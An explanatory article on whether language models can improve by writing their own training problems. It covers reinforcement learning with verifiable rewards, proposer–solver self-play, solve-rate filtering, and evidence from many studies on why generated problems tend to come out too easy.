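# Self-generated training problems: whether language models can improve by writing their own curricula

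## What does it mean for a model to write its own training problems?

A language model is a program that continues text. Much of what these models can now do in mathematics and programming comes from practice: a model attempts many problems, a computer marks the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that earned good marks. Self-generated training problems are problems that a model, rather than a person, writes for itself or for another model. Competition setters and textbook authors are slow and expensive, whereas a model can keep writing problems for as long as someone pays for the computing. But generated problems are often trivial, broken or nearly identical to each other, and it is not obvious that a model can learn anything from its own questions that it did not already know.

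### Learning from marked attempts

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece at random from probabilities it computes, so it may answer the same hard question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the variation between rollouts to train the model. The training program samples several rollouts on one problem, a verifier marks each of them, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make the correct rollouts more probable and the incorrect ones less probable. The verifier can be anything that marks answers mechanically, such as a comparison with a stored answer, tests that code must pass, or a proof checker like Lean, which confirms a mathematical proof step by step.

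The standard example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each training step took 32 questions and sampled 16 rollouts on each. Leaving aside a separate reward for layout, a correct rollout earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0, and the weight of rollout $i$ in the update (its advantage) was

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over the 16 rewards for that question. Suppose 4 of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets a push of +1.73 and each incorrect one a push of −0.58. After 10,400 such steps the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school students, had gone from 15.6% to 77.9%.

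The older method, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate worked solutions. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Absolute Zero* that RLVR needs only problems and a way of marking the answers, and the model finds its own reasoning. But RLVR does need a lot of problems. DeepSeek's 10,400 training steps amounted to 1.6 passes through its training set, which works out at roughly 208,000 different questions, each with a checkable answer.

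### Solve rate and pass@k

The solver is the model that attempts the problems, and a problem's solve rate is the fraction of the solver's attempts that are correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes three exercises that Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, solved at rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The easiest is to write a function that adds one to every number in a list, and the hardest is to write one that undoes a cipher that rotates letters in groups of three.

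A related quantity, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k rollouts is correct. If the solve rate is $p$, all k rollouts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. For the three Codex exercises that gives:

| Solve rate | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | nearly 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |

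In practice $p$ is unknown and has to be estimated from a sample. Chen and colleagues draw $n$ rollouts, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, which is the fraction of all $k$-rollout subsets that contain at least one correct rollout. With 8 rollouts and 2 correct, the estimated solve rate is 0.25 and the estimated pass@4 is 79%. Putting 0.25 into the simpler formula would give 68%, but Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased.

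On the full test of 164 exercises, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. So on many exercises the model could write a working program but usually didn't. This gap matters for judging any kind of practice, because training may only make a model reliably solve problems it used to solve one time in fifty. That is useful, but it is different from getting the model to solve a problem it had never solved in thousands of tries.

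### One cycle, with a toy problem

Problem-writing adds a second role, the proposer. (Papers also call it the challenger, conjecturer, questioner, setter or teacher.) In the system that Zhao and colleagues built, the problems concern short Python programs. Say the proposer writes this one:

```
def f(xs):
    total = 0
    for i, x in enumerate(xs):
        if i % 2 == 0:
            total += x
        else:
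            total -= x
    return total * len(xs)
```

The proposer also writes an input, [5, 2, 7, 1], but does not have to work out the output, because the computer runs the program and stores the result, 36, as the answer. The solver then receives the program and the input and has to predict the output without running any code. If three of eight rollouts answer 36, four skip the final multiplication and answer 9, and one makes a different mistake, the solve rate is 3/8.

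Training then updates both roles. The solver's update is ordinary RLVR, which makes the three rollouts that reached 36 more probable. The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate and is high for problems that the solver often fails but sometimes solves, so the proposer becomes more likely to write programs of this kind. The cycle then repeats with a slightly different solver and proposer.

Between the two roles is a gate, a filter that determines which problems enter the training pool. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the program must run without an error and return something, use no software packages from a list of risky ones, and give the same output when run twice. Problems that pass go into a store. Each new request to the proposer includes a few stored problems and an instruction to write something different from them. The store initially held a single program, which returned its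 input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues note that the model could have begun without it.

The scheme works because running a program is much easier than predicting what it will do, so the proposer can set problems whose answers it could not have found itself. Ordinary mathematics problems written in words have no interpreter to compute the answer, so it has to come from another source. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), for instance, labels each problem by majority vote, using the answer that most of the solver's own rollouts agree on.

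### Who writes for whom

"A model writing its own training problems" covers at least three arrangements, and results from one do not automatically carry over to another.

The simplest is a fixed pipeline that rewrites or extends seed problems, the existing problems that a generator starts from. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. For each request, they showed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, eight instructions from the pool (six human-written, two generated) and had it write new ones, along with inputs and answers. A filter removed any instruction that shared too much wording with an earlier one. They then trained GPT-3 itself to imitate the answers to the resulting 52,445 instructions. Its score on a benchmark of unseen tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of a version that OpenAI had trained with human-written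 data. When one of the team checked a sample of 200, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 54% of the items had a valid instruction, input and answer. The pipeline did not adjust to how training went, and GPT-3 wrote the same sort of task from beginning to end.

In distillation, as the term is used here, a strong model writes training problems for a weaker one. The word more often refers to training a small model on a large one's written-out solutions, which DeepSeek-AI also did. *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used a group of strong teacher models to turn 340 expert-written finance questions into more than 14,000 new ones. Training the small model Qwen3-4B on them raised its score by 6.9 points on one finance benchmark and 2.4 on another. Distillation is a sensible way to get a good small model, but it is weak evidence that a model can improve itself,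 because the teachers may have supplied whatever the student lacked. It also can't improve the strongest model available, which has no stronger teacher.

In the remaining arrangement, the one in the toy example, the proposer and solver start from the same model and train together. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the general loop. Some systems, such as Absolute Zero, keep a single set of weights and switch roles by changing the instructions. Others, including R-Zero, make two copies and let their weights diverge. Either way, the proposer can change as the solver improves. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this matters because a pool of problems produced by people or an unchanging generator stays the same while the learner improves, and the learner stops improving once it has used the pool up. *Scaling Self-Play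 with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct support for this. When the researchers froze their proposer, the solver soon mastered the kind of problem it produced.

Joint training raises the question of self-improvement most clearly, because only the verifier has to come from outside the model. Actual systems are a little less self-contained. Yu and colleagues, for example, show their proposer up to five human-written problems at a time.

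### Why chess is a misleading guide

People who build these systems often cite AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. They hope a language model could learn in a similar way from problems it writes itself.

In chess self-play, the rules determine the result of every game, and the opponent is a copy of the player, so the difficulty rises as the player improves. A proposer has to create both a way to judge answers and a suitable level of difficulty. Bailey and colleagues point out that in general it would have to write the marking scheme as well as the problem. They avoid this by working in Lean, where the proposer states a theorem and the checker verifies any proof of it. But Lean doesn't ensure that the theorems are suitably difficult, and it accepts a proof of a pointless theorem as readily as a proof of an interesting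 one.

Setting the right difficulty is hard because the proposer and solver have different roles, whereas both players in chess can win only by finding better moves. A proposer rewarded whenever the solver fails could win every round by asking for the factors of a thousand-digit number or by writing a question that has no answer. If it is rewarded when the solver succeeds, it can write trivially easy questions. Liu and colleagues describe both problems and another difference from games. A chess program that beats last week's version has improved at exactly what its makers wanted, but the aim with a language model is general ability, which may or may not improve as the model gets better at solving its own problems.

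Bailey and colleagues report that improvement levels off on long runs with existing methods in which a model writes its own training problems, although they write that "in principle, nothing bounds their learning". Yu and colleagues call self-play "surprisingly brittle" when it moves from games to language.

### Two earlier designs

Both difficulties are older than language models. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposed a system that searches for pairs of a new task and a modification to the current solver. It accepts a pair only if the old solver fails the task, the modified solver succeeds, and the modified solver can still do every previously accepted task. It takes the first qualifying pair that the search finds and checks, which favours simple pairs. This strict test guarantees that each accepted task adds a new ability, but not that the ability is useful. Schmidhuber argues that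 the system would not invent trivial tasks forever, because storage eventually runs out and forces the solver to reuse old code for new tasks. Well before then, he expects the search will often find solutions that reuse code sooner than ones that don't. He also concedes that self-made tasks may not help with tasks set from outside, and might even slow the system down on them.

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, used a different way to check success. Two roles, Alice and Bob, take turns controlling the same simulated body. Alice sets a task by doing it, moving about and perhaps flipping a light switch before stopping. Bob must then either undo the changes or, after a reset, repeat them. In the repeat version, every task is possible because Alice has just done it, and checking Bob's success only requires comparing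 two states of the world.

The rewards determine how hard Alice makes the tasks. If Alice takes time $t_A$ and Bob takes $t_B$, Bob receives $-\gamma t_B$ and Alice receives $\gamma\max(0, t_B - t_A)$, where $\gamma$ sets the scale. If Bob fails, $t_B$ is the time that was left in the episode when Alice stopped. For example, in a 30-step episode with $\gamma = 1$, if Alice stops after 5 steps and Bob fails, $t_B$ is 25 and Alice earns 20. If Alice stops after 20 steps and Bob fails, $t_B$ is 10 and Alice earns nothing. Alice's best strategy is therefore to find the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do.

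This worked as intended in a toy corridor of 25 positions. An Alice that moved at random helped Bob early on but later held Bob back, because Bob never saw a long walk. A trained Alice set longer walks as Bob improved, and this version eventually matched an established method that rewards an agent for visiting unfamiliar places. However, the practice task and the final test were essentially the same in the corridor, so the result provides little evidence about transfer. The experiments in mazes and other simulated worlds provide better evidence because the two differed, and practice with Alice reduced the number of test episodes Bob needed in those experiments.

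Five years later, Wang and colleagues had the model write tasks in ordinary language. This allowed a far wider range of tasks, but the results could no longer be checked automatically. The 54% figure is a rough measure of how much that loss mattered with GPT-3.

### Running out of human problems

Interest in the joint arrangement grew in 2025, largely because strong models were running out of human-written problems they could still learn from. If a model gets every rollout on a problem right, training has no failures to compare with the successes. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 rollouts from a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. The model never failed on 2,455 problems and failed between one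 and seven times on another 2,147. Further RLVR on the full set raised its average over five benchmarks from 40.6% to 40.9%.

Larger collections have the same problem. Lu and colleagues pooled about 78,000 open-source mathematics problems and gave OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b eight attempts at each. The model gave a mix of right and wrong answers on only 12.2% of the problems. It failed every attempt on 6.3% and solved the rest, about four-fifths of the collection, every time. Training on the whole collection raised its benchmark average by 1.1 points.

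Harder problems cost more to write, and developers have been willing to pay for them. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments. These are tasks packaged with the software that runs and marks them.

An alternative to writing new problems is to reuse old ones that the model no longer learns from when it starts them from scratch. Kim and colleagues took the 2,147 problems that their model almost always solved and started it partway through one of its own rare wrong attempts, so that it had to recover. This training brought the average to 44.5%, compared with 44.0% from training on the same number of fresh problems of medium difficulty.

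## Which problems can a model learn from?

Because of how RLVR calculates updates, a problem has no effect on the solver if every rollout on it earns the same reward.

### Why identical marks cancel

DeepSeek-AI's training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each rollout only with the other rollouts on the same problem. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation for now, rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ has the advantage

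$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

If every rollout in the group is correct, every reward is 1 and so is the mean, so every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. If every rollout fails, every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. In both cases the problem contributes nothing to the update. The standard deviation is also zero, so the advantages can't be normalized by dividing by it. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, sets every advantage to zero in this case.

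*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a direct test using 190 problems that a small model had either solved in all 512 rollouts or failed in all 512. Training on these problems alone produced no advantage signal, and the main influence on the weights was a penalty term that keeps the model close to its starting point. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three algorithms besides GRPO under which a problem with no correct rollout contributes nothing.

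What matters in practice, then, is how often a group comes out mixed. If the solve rate is $p$, eight rollouts all succeed with probability $p^8$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^8$, so the chance of a mixed group is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

| Solve rate $p$ | Variance $p(1-p)$ | Chance that 8 rollouts are mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 99% |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.16 | 83% |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.048 | 34% |
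| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.0099 | 8% |

A solver that fails a problem one time in a hundred can still learn from it, but with groups of eight rollouts, about twelve of every thirteen groups are wasted because they contain no failures. Doubling the group to 16 rollouts raises the chance of getting both successes and failures only from 8% to 15%.

### What the variance does and does not tell

The middle column of the table is the variance of a reward that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It is zero at both ends of the scale and largest at $p = 0.5$. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, call this quantity a question's learnability, and they connect it to progress with an inequality:

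$$J_{\text{after}} - J_{\text{before}} \approx \beta\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2 \le \beta\;\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^2\;p(1-p)$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $\beta$ is the step size, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to a rollout. The factor $\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^2$ measures how much a small change in the weights alters what the model writes. The proof assumes that certain terms in the gradient are uncorrelated, and its first step holds only for small updates.

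The inequality sets a ceiling on how much a problem can improve the model in one step. This ceiling is low when the variance is low, but high variance doesn't guarantee a large improvement. The ceiling also depends on the algorithm. Foster and colleagues note that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the factor $p(1-p)$. Two other calculations for GRPO do peak at $p = 0.5$. In *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate the average absolute advantage as $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses a simplified model of the training dynamics, in which the change per step is proportional to $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$. Compared with a problem at $p = 0.5$, one at 0.8 therefore has the same ceiling, 80% of the average advantage, or 51% of the predicted progress, depending on the formula. In theory, problems at 0 and 1 are useless, but there is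 no firm theoretical reason to aim for exactly 0.5.

Selecting by variance has helped in experiments. Foster and colleagues drew at least four times as many questions as they needed, had the model attempt each one eight times, and trained on those with the highest variance. In five comparisons on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, this matched the best test accuracy of ordinary training in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps and finished 1.6 to 2.7 points higher. Each step took more computation, because the model also had to attempt the questions that were then discarded. Koyluoglu avoided this extra computation by predicting which problems would give mixed results, and training improved a 1.7-billion-parameter model by 5.4 points instead of 4.1.

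But a model can't always learn from a high-variance question. Foster and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether a coin someone has just flipped came up heads or tails. A solver that guesses is right half the time, so the question has the highest possible variance, but there is nothing to learn from it. They also tried to improve a model that had already gone through heavy reinforcement learning. They found many high-variance questions, but training on them barely raised the model's scores.

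*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) reports that many hard problems stay unlearned even though some of the rollouts on them are correct. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) re-examined these problems with a model of half a billion parameters and found that it did learn them, but slowly. Average reward on them rose by 0.04 per hundred training steps, compared with 0.11 on the problems labelled learnable and 0.38 on easy ones. A shortage of mixed groups, in which some rollouts succeed and others fail, explains only part of the gap, because 35 of the 156 slow problems contributed to at least as many updates as the average learnable problem but still improved more slowly. Chakma and colleagues used a shorter length limit in training than the original study, so the exact rates may not carry over.

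Chakma and colleagues also cast doubt on the solve rates that training programs rely on. They labelled a problem as hard if its measured solve rate was at most 0.1, and calculated how much the sets of hard problems from two independent measurements of the same model would overlap. With 8 rollouts per problem, the overlap (problems in both sets as a share of problems in either) would be only 63%, and with 16 rollouts it would be 73%. An overlap of 90% would take roughly 242 rollouts per problem. A filter that selects generated problems using eight rollouts will therefore often misclassify problems near its cut-off.

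### The learnable band

A solver's learnable band is the set of problems it sometimes solves and sometimes fails under a given length limit. About 88% of the 78,000 problems that Lu and colleagues assembled fell outside this band for gpt-oss-120b. For weaker solvers, fewer problems are too easy but more are too hard. Koyluoglu found that 51.4% of 37,970 mathematics problems gave the small model Qwen3-1.7B no signal. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3-4B-Instruct correctly answered fewer than half of the problems in another large collection, even with 32 attempts at each.

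To test whether the unproductive problems matter, Lu and colleagues sampled 6,922 problems with the same mix of difficulties as their full collection. They trained copies of gpt-oss-120b on the whole sample, on the 862 problems that gave mixed results, and on a stricter set of 696 that also had at least one correct rollout finishing within the training limit. After about one pass through the data, both smaller sets produced higher accuracy than the whole sample. The whole sample included the same 862 useful problems, so the rest seem to have done some harm, perhaps by leaving each batch with only a few problems that contributed to the update. In a separate, larger comparison, training on the filtered part of the full collection raised the model's benchmark average by 5.8 points, compared with 1.1 points for training on everything.

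Whether a problem falls in the band depends on the solver. Lu and colleagues took 15,470 problems that GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, did not solve every time, and gave them to gpt-oss-120b under the same length limit. Changing the solver moved 32.3% of them between the categories of never, sometimes and always solved. Some of those moves must be luck, because eight rollouts are unreliable, but a problem that suits one model clearly may not suit another.

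The length limit also affects which problems look too hard. Models write out their reasoning in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a rollout that hits the limit before reaching an answer counts as a failure. When Lu and colleagues raised the limit for gpt-oss-120b from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share of problems it never solved dropped from 33.1% to 10.6%, so about two-thirds of the apparently hard problems had only needed more tokens.

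Models do learn from problems of this kind, though they may not learn new mathematics. Qu and colleagues found that models often learn them easily by compressing their reasoning. This may also explain an odd result in Lu and colleagues' larger comparison. The model trained on the filtered problems was 5.8 points ahead of the untrained one when both could write 16,000 tokens, the limit used in training, but 3.9 points behind when they could write 32,000. It probably learned in part to finish sooner, which helps less when the limit is higher. On a much harder set of 47 competition problems, however, the trained model stayed ahead at every limit tested.

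### Problems the solver never solves

A model trained with ordinary RLVR could never learn from a problem whose solve rate was exactly zero, but no number of failures can prove that the rate is zero. Chakma and colleagues list 218 problems that an exclusion rule removed because they earned no reward during training. Their model later solved 116 of them at least once in 128 attempts. Hard problems can therefore enter the band by luck, or because the solver improves on other problems.

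Most problems that a model fails in every attempt before training remain unsolved afterward, at least in the one run that tracked this closely. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, found 147 problems in a set of 2,000 that Qwen3-1.7B failed in all 64 attempts. They then trained the model on the full set for 1,200 steps and tested it on the 147 along the way. The share it solved at least once in eight attempts rose to about 24% within the first 400 steps and then levelled off.

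Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested ways to train a model that earns no rewards, using a puzzle whose difficulty they could control. The model reads a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph and has to find the path from the centre to a named endpoint. Their model, with 1.5 billion parameters, never succeeded on graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, and neither did three more elaborate methods. Two of those methods reward individual reasoning steps according to whether they raise the chance of success, so they give no reward when that chance is zero both before and after a step. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried estimating the chance with a stronger model, but the answers of the model being trained degenerated into repetition.

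Changing the data worked where changing the algorithm had not. When half of the training problems were graphs with five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the large graphs too. But other easy graphs were no help:

| Easier graphs in the training mix | What the model learned | Solved the 10 × 10 graphs? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | A search that also works on larger graphs | Yes |
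| 2 branches of 5 nodes | To explore two branches and then answer | No |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | To look up the answer without backtracking | No |
| All three kinds together | To solve every size in the mix | Yes |

The two failures show that training on solvable problems can leave a model with a shortcut that is useless on the harder task. Mixing all the sizes removed the need to know in advance which one would help. Prakash and Buvanesh tested one small model on one puzzle, and they leave open whether the result extends to mathematics or programming.

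Programming puzzles provide similar evidence. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a small language for sorting robots by their coloured tapes. In one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at every problem, and plain GRPO did not improve it. Training first on an easier family about matching patterns in the tape led to near-complete mastery of the target puzzles. Training first on another family, about as difficult but about treating the tape as a number, did not have this effect.

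Sun and colleagues also succeeded with a different method, first giving partial credit for each test a program passed and then returning to all-or-nothing scoring. The success rate then stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before rising abruptly to nearly 100%. On a harder family of problems, the success rate stayed at zero even with partial credit.

Qu and colleagues provide the main evidence against relying on easier problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard mathematics problems, either alone or mixed with 256 that it already solved about 30% of the time. The mixture helped at first, but the model could eventually solve fewer of the hard problems than when it trained on them alone. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference: the updates mostly improve performance on problems where the model already earns rewards. In a smaller experiment with one hard problem and one closely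 related easy problem, the interference was weaker, but the model still took longer to learn the hard problem than it did without the easy one.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the easier graphs require the same procedure as the hard ones, whereas two mathematics problems of different difficulty may have little in common. Qu and colleagues matched the "closely related" pair by how similar their wording was, so even those two problems may not have shared a method.

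The order of the problems also matters. When Chen, Lu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle strictly from easiest to hardest, it scored 55% on test puzzles of the same difficulties, compared with 86% when the order was random.

A hint on a hard problem can serve the same purpose as an easier problem. Zhu and Han showed their solver the first quarter of a stronger model's reasoning on each of the 147 problems, and its chance of at least one success in eight attempts rose from 2.2% to 34%. Training on 128 of these problems while gradually withdrawing the hints then worked slightly better on average than ordinary training on all 2,000. Qu and colleagues had similar success using the opening steps of written solutions as hints. But someone has to supply those solutions, just as partial credit requires tests that can detect a partly correct answer.

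Without that kind of help, a solver that always fails a problem can make progress only through other problems that it sometimes solves. Easy problems are therefore essential steps towards harder ones, but they are useless once the solver has mastered them, unless training starts it from one of its own mistakes, as Kim and colleagues did. A proposer needs to do more than generate problems with a suitable solve rate. The model could solve the graphs with two branches and earned plenty of rewards on them, but it learned to stop searching after two branches.

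## Why do generated problems tend to come out too easy?

Developers who train models on generated problems often complain that the problems are too easy. Before filtering, the output usually contains many problems that the solver always gets right, but also many that it never gets right, a lot of which are broken. The filters that remove broken problems also remove many good hard ones, so the problems that reach the solver are mostly easy.

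### Mastered problems and near-copies

People call a generated problem trivial either because the solver has mastered it or because it is a near-copy of an old problem, with new numbers or a new story. If the solver has mastered a problem, every rollout is correct, so rollouts are enough to identify it, and the solver learns nothing from training on it. Finding near-copies requires comparing generated problems with existing ones.

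A near-copy can still be useful. If a solver applies some method correctly six times in ten, the same problem with new numbers will produce a mix of successes and failures. But near-copies tend to be easier than novel problems. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) had language models write new problems by adding, removing or changing conditions in problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. Expert contestants judged the results. The problems they considered novel were on average 498 points harder than the source problems on the site's difficulty scale, while the others were only about 108 points harder. On that scale, anything up to 2000 counts as easy to medium and 3000 as very hard. Of the problems that passed the automatic checks, 23% had a novel or creative design.

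Starting from an old problem doesn't make the result a copy. Zhou and colleagues interviewed eight human problem-setters, who all said they often start that way too.

### What generators write before filtering

*SPARQ* (Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed measurements. Google's Gemma-2-27B wrote variations on the 7,500 MATH training problems, and the smaller Gemma-2-9B attempted each variation 16 times. The researchers tried four versions of the method, generated about 320,000 new problems with each, and kept those with solve rates between 0.1 and 0.9. On average they kept about 80,000, or one in four, though with the simplest version they kept about half. Most of the discarded problems had a solve rate of exactly 0 or exactly 1, and Havrilla and colleagues report that more were at 0 than at 1.

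So these problems were not too easy on the whole. But a solve rate of 0 doesn't show that a problem is hard, because the solver's answers were compared with the generator's own answer, which could be wrong. When Havrilla and colleagues had a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, solve a sample of the problems, it disagreed with the generator far more often on those with low solve rates. (Gemini presumably makes more mistakes on hard problems too, which would exaggerate the pattern.)

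One generated problem was to find the quadratic polynomial with real coefficients that has −2i as a root and 5 as its constant term. The correct answer is $\tfrac{5}{4}x^2 + 5$. The generator's answer was $x^2 + 9$, which has neither the right root nor the right constant term. The solver matched the generator's answer in 2 of 16 rollouts, so the problem went into the training pool as a hard one.

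In *SwS*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar distribution of solve rates after removing many of the bad problems. They had Llama 3.3 70B write new problems on topics that a solver kept failing, for each of four solvers with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Nearly 35% of the problems had a solve rate between 25% and 75%, but the two largest groups were problems the solver always got right and problems it always got wrong. The 35% must be a share of the problems that passed earlier filters, because one of those filters, a quality check, had already removed 78% of the problems it examined. The 3-billion-parameter solver had the most always-wrong problems and the 32-billion-parameter solver had the most always-right ones, as one would expect when solvers of different strength attempt similar problems.

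Asking for a particular difficulty helps only a little. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a proposer writes specifications for programs and a formal verifier checks the solver's code. The prompt tells the proposer how difficult the new problem should be and shows it earlier problems labelled by difficulty. For a problem with solve rate $p$, the variance $p(1-p)$ limits how much a solver can learn. If the solve rates in a set of problems have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the average variance is $m(1-m) - s^2$. The last two columns below follow from the reported means and standard deviations.

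| Difficulty requested | Mean solve rate | Standard deviation | Largest possible standard deviation | Average $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Medium | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Hard | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.08 |

The standard deviation reaches its maximum only when every problem has a solve rate of 0 or 1. All three sets come fairly close to that maximum, so most of their problems must have solve rates near 0 or 1, even in the "medium" set. Measuring each solve rate with only a few rollouts makes the spread look somewhat larger than it is. Requesting hard problems roughly tripled the average variance to 0.08, still far below the maximum of 0.25.

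The problems that the strongest models write clearly skew easy. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had 19 leading models from early 2026 each write 30 mathematics problems and attempt the other models' problems. The prompts described the exercise as a competition and asked for difficult problems, and the models then had a chance to make their drafts harder. Only 11 of the 570 problems were ill-posed, and 39% of the remaining 559 were solved by every other model. Even the best author, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote problems that the other models solved 62.9% of the time on average.

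Weaker generators seem to fail mostly by writing too few problems of medium difficulty, and many of their hard ones are broken. Stronger generators make fewer mistakes, and their problems are easier for solvers of similar strength. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure of this, but the trend across solver sizes in Liang and colleagues' data fits it.

### Do generators default to textbook problems?

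A common explanation is that language models write what is probable, and their training data contains far more standard exercises than original competition problems. This is plausible but still a conjecture, because none of these studies traced generated problems back to the training data.

The problems do seem to have come about this way. Zhou and colleagues found that models tend to combine known algorithms and tricks within familiar frameworks, and that the resulting problems test knowledge and careful implementation more than clever observation. Xu and colleagues report that weaker problem-writing models fall back on textbook exercises. For example, Grok 4.20 wrote an algebra question about 91st roots of unity that follows directly from a standard formula, and every model solved it. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked how many groups of order 2024 satisfy an unusual condition, which no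 formula answers directly, and only 8 of 19 models solved it.

There is better evidence that first drafts are easier than they need to be. Xu and colleagues took the four strongest authors and compared three ways of prompting them:

| How the model wrote the problem | Share of attempts that failed |
|---|---|
| Directly, given only a mathematical field | 5.1% |
| After first writing its own instructions for a hard problem | 9.5% |
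| As above, then revising the problem to make it harder | 25.0% |

The models were the same in every row, so the low failure rate on direct drafts reflects the problems they write by default, not the hardest they can write. *SAND-Math* (2025) offers similar evidence. Its pipeline uses no seed problems and revises drafts to make them harder. The resulting collection was harder than earlier synthetic ones and comparable to some popular human-written ones.

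Revising a problem to make it harder can also fail. In *CoDiQ* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model is prompted to revise an easy problem up to eight times, making it harder each time. The process stops when a new version is unsolvable or easier than the last. About 26,100 runs ended with a problem judged unsolvable, most often because the new version left out a definition or contained contradictory conditions. Another 12,916 ended with an easier problem, typically because the model had simplified a constraint, reduced the range of the numbers or dropped a condition that made the problem difficult.

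### Does the generator have to be able to solve its own problems?

Most generators must supply an answer with each problem, so rewarding or selecting them for correct answers favors problems they can solve. The reward in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) creates this incentive. A proposer writes planning problems, such as how to divide a budget, together with a program that solves them. Standard optimization software computes the true answer independently, and the proposer's reward is capped if its program gets a different one.

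Nobody has isolated how much this requirement lowers difficulty. Models can still write sound problems that they can't solve, and about 4.2% of the problems in Zhou and colleagues' experiments were of this kind. To work around the requirement, Zhou and colleagues have the model write two programs for each problem, an efficient one that may contain mistakes and a slow one that is simple enough to be trusted on small cases. They keep the problem only if the two programs agree, which raised the share of correct reference solutions from 86% to 94%.

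A wrong reference answer can also make a good problem look impossible. In Xu and colleagues' study, Kimi K2.5 generated the problem of counting the subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 that contain no two members differing by 1, 2, 10 or 11. Its answer was 199, but the correct answer is 98, which 16 of 19 models found. A training program that used Kimi's answer to grade solutions would have marked those 16 as wrong and probably discarded the problem as too hard.

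If generators could write only what they can solve, the best solvers should also be the best authors. Xu and colleagues tested this by rating both abilities. Their model assumes that a solver of ability $s$ succeeds on a problem of difficulty $d$ with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-d)}}$$

and estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from about 10,000 attempts. An author's rating is the average difficulty of its valid problems, with a limit on the credit for problems that it answered incorrectly itself.

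| Model and reasoning effort | Solver rating (rank) | Author rating (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 2268 (1st) | 1473 (2nd) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2214 (2nd) | 1624 (1st) |
| Grok 4.20, high | 1950 (7th) | 1020 (19th) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 1264 (19th) | 1226 (8th) |

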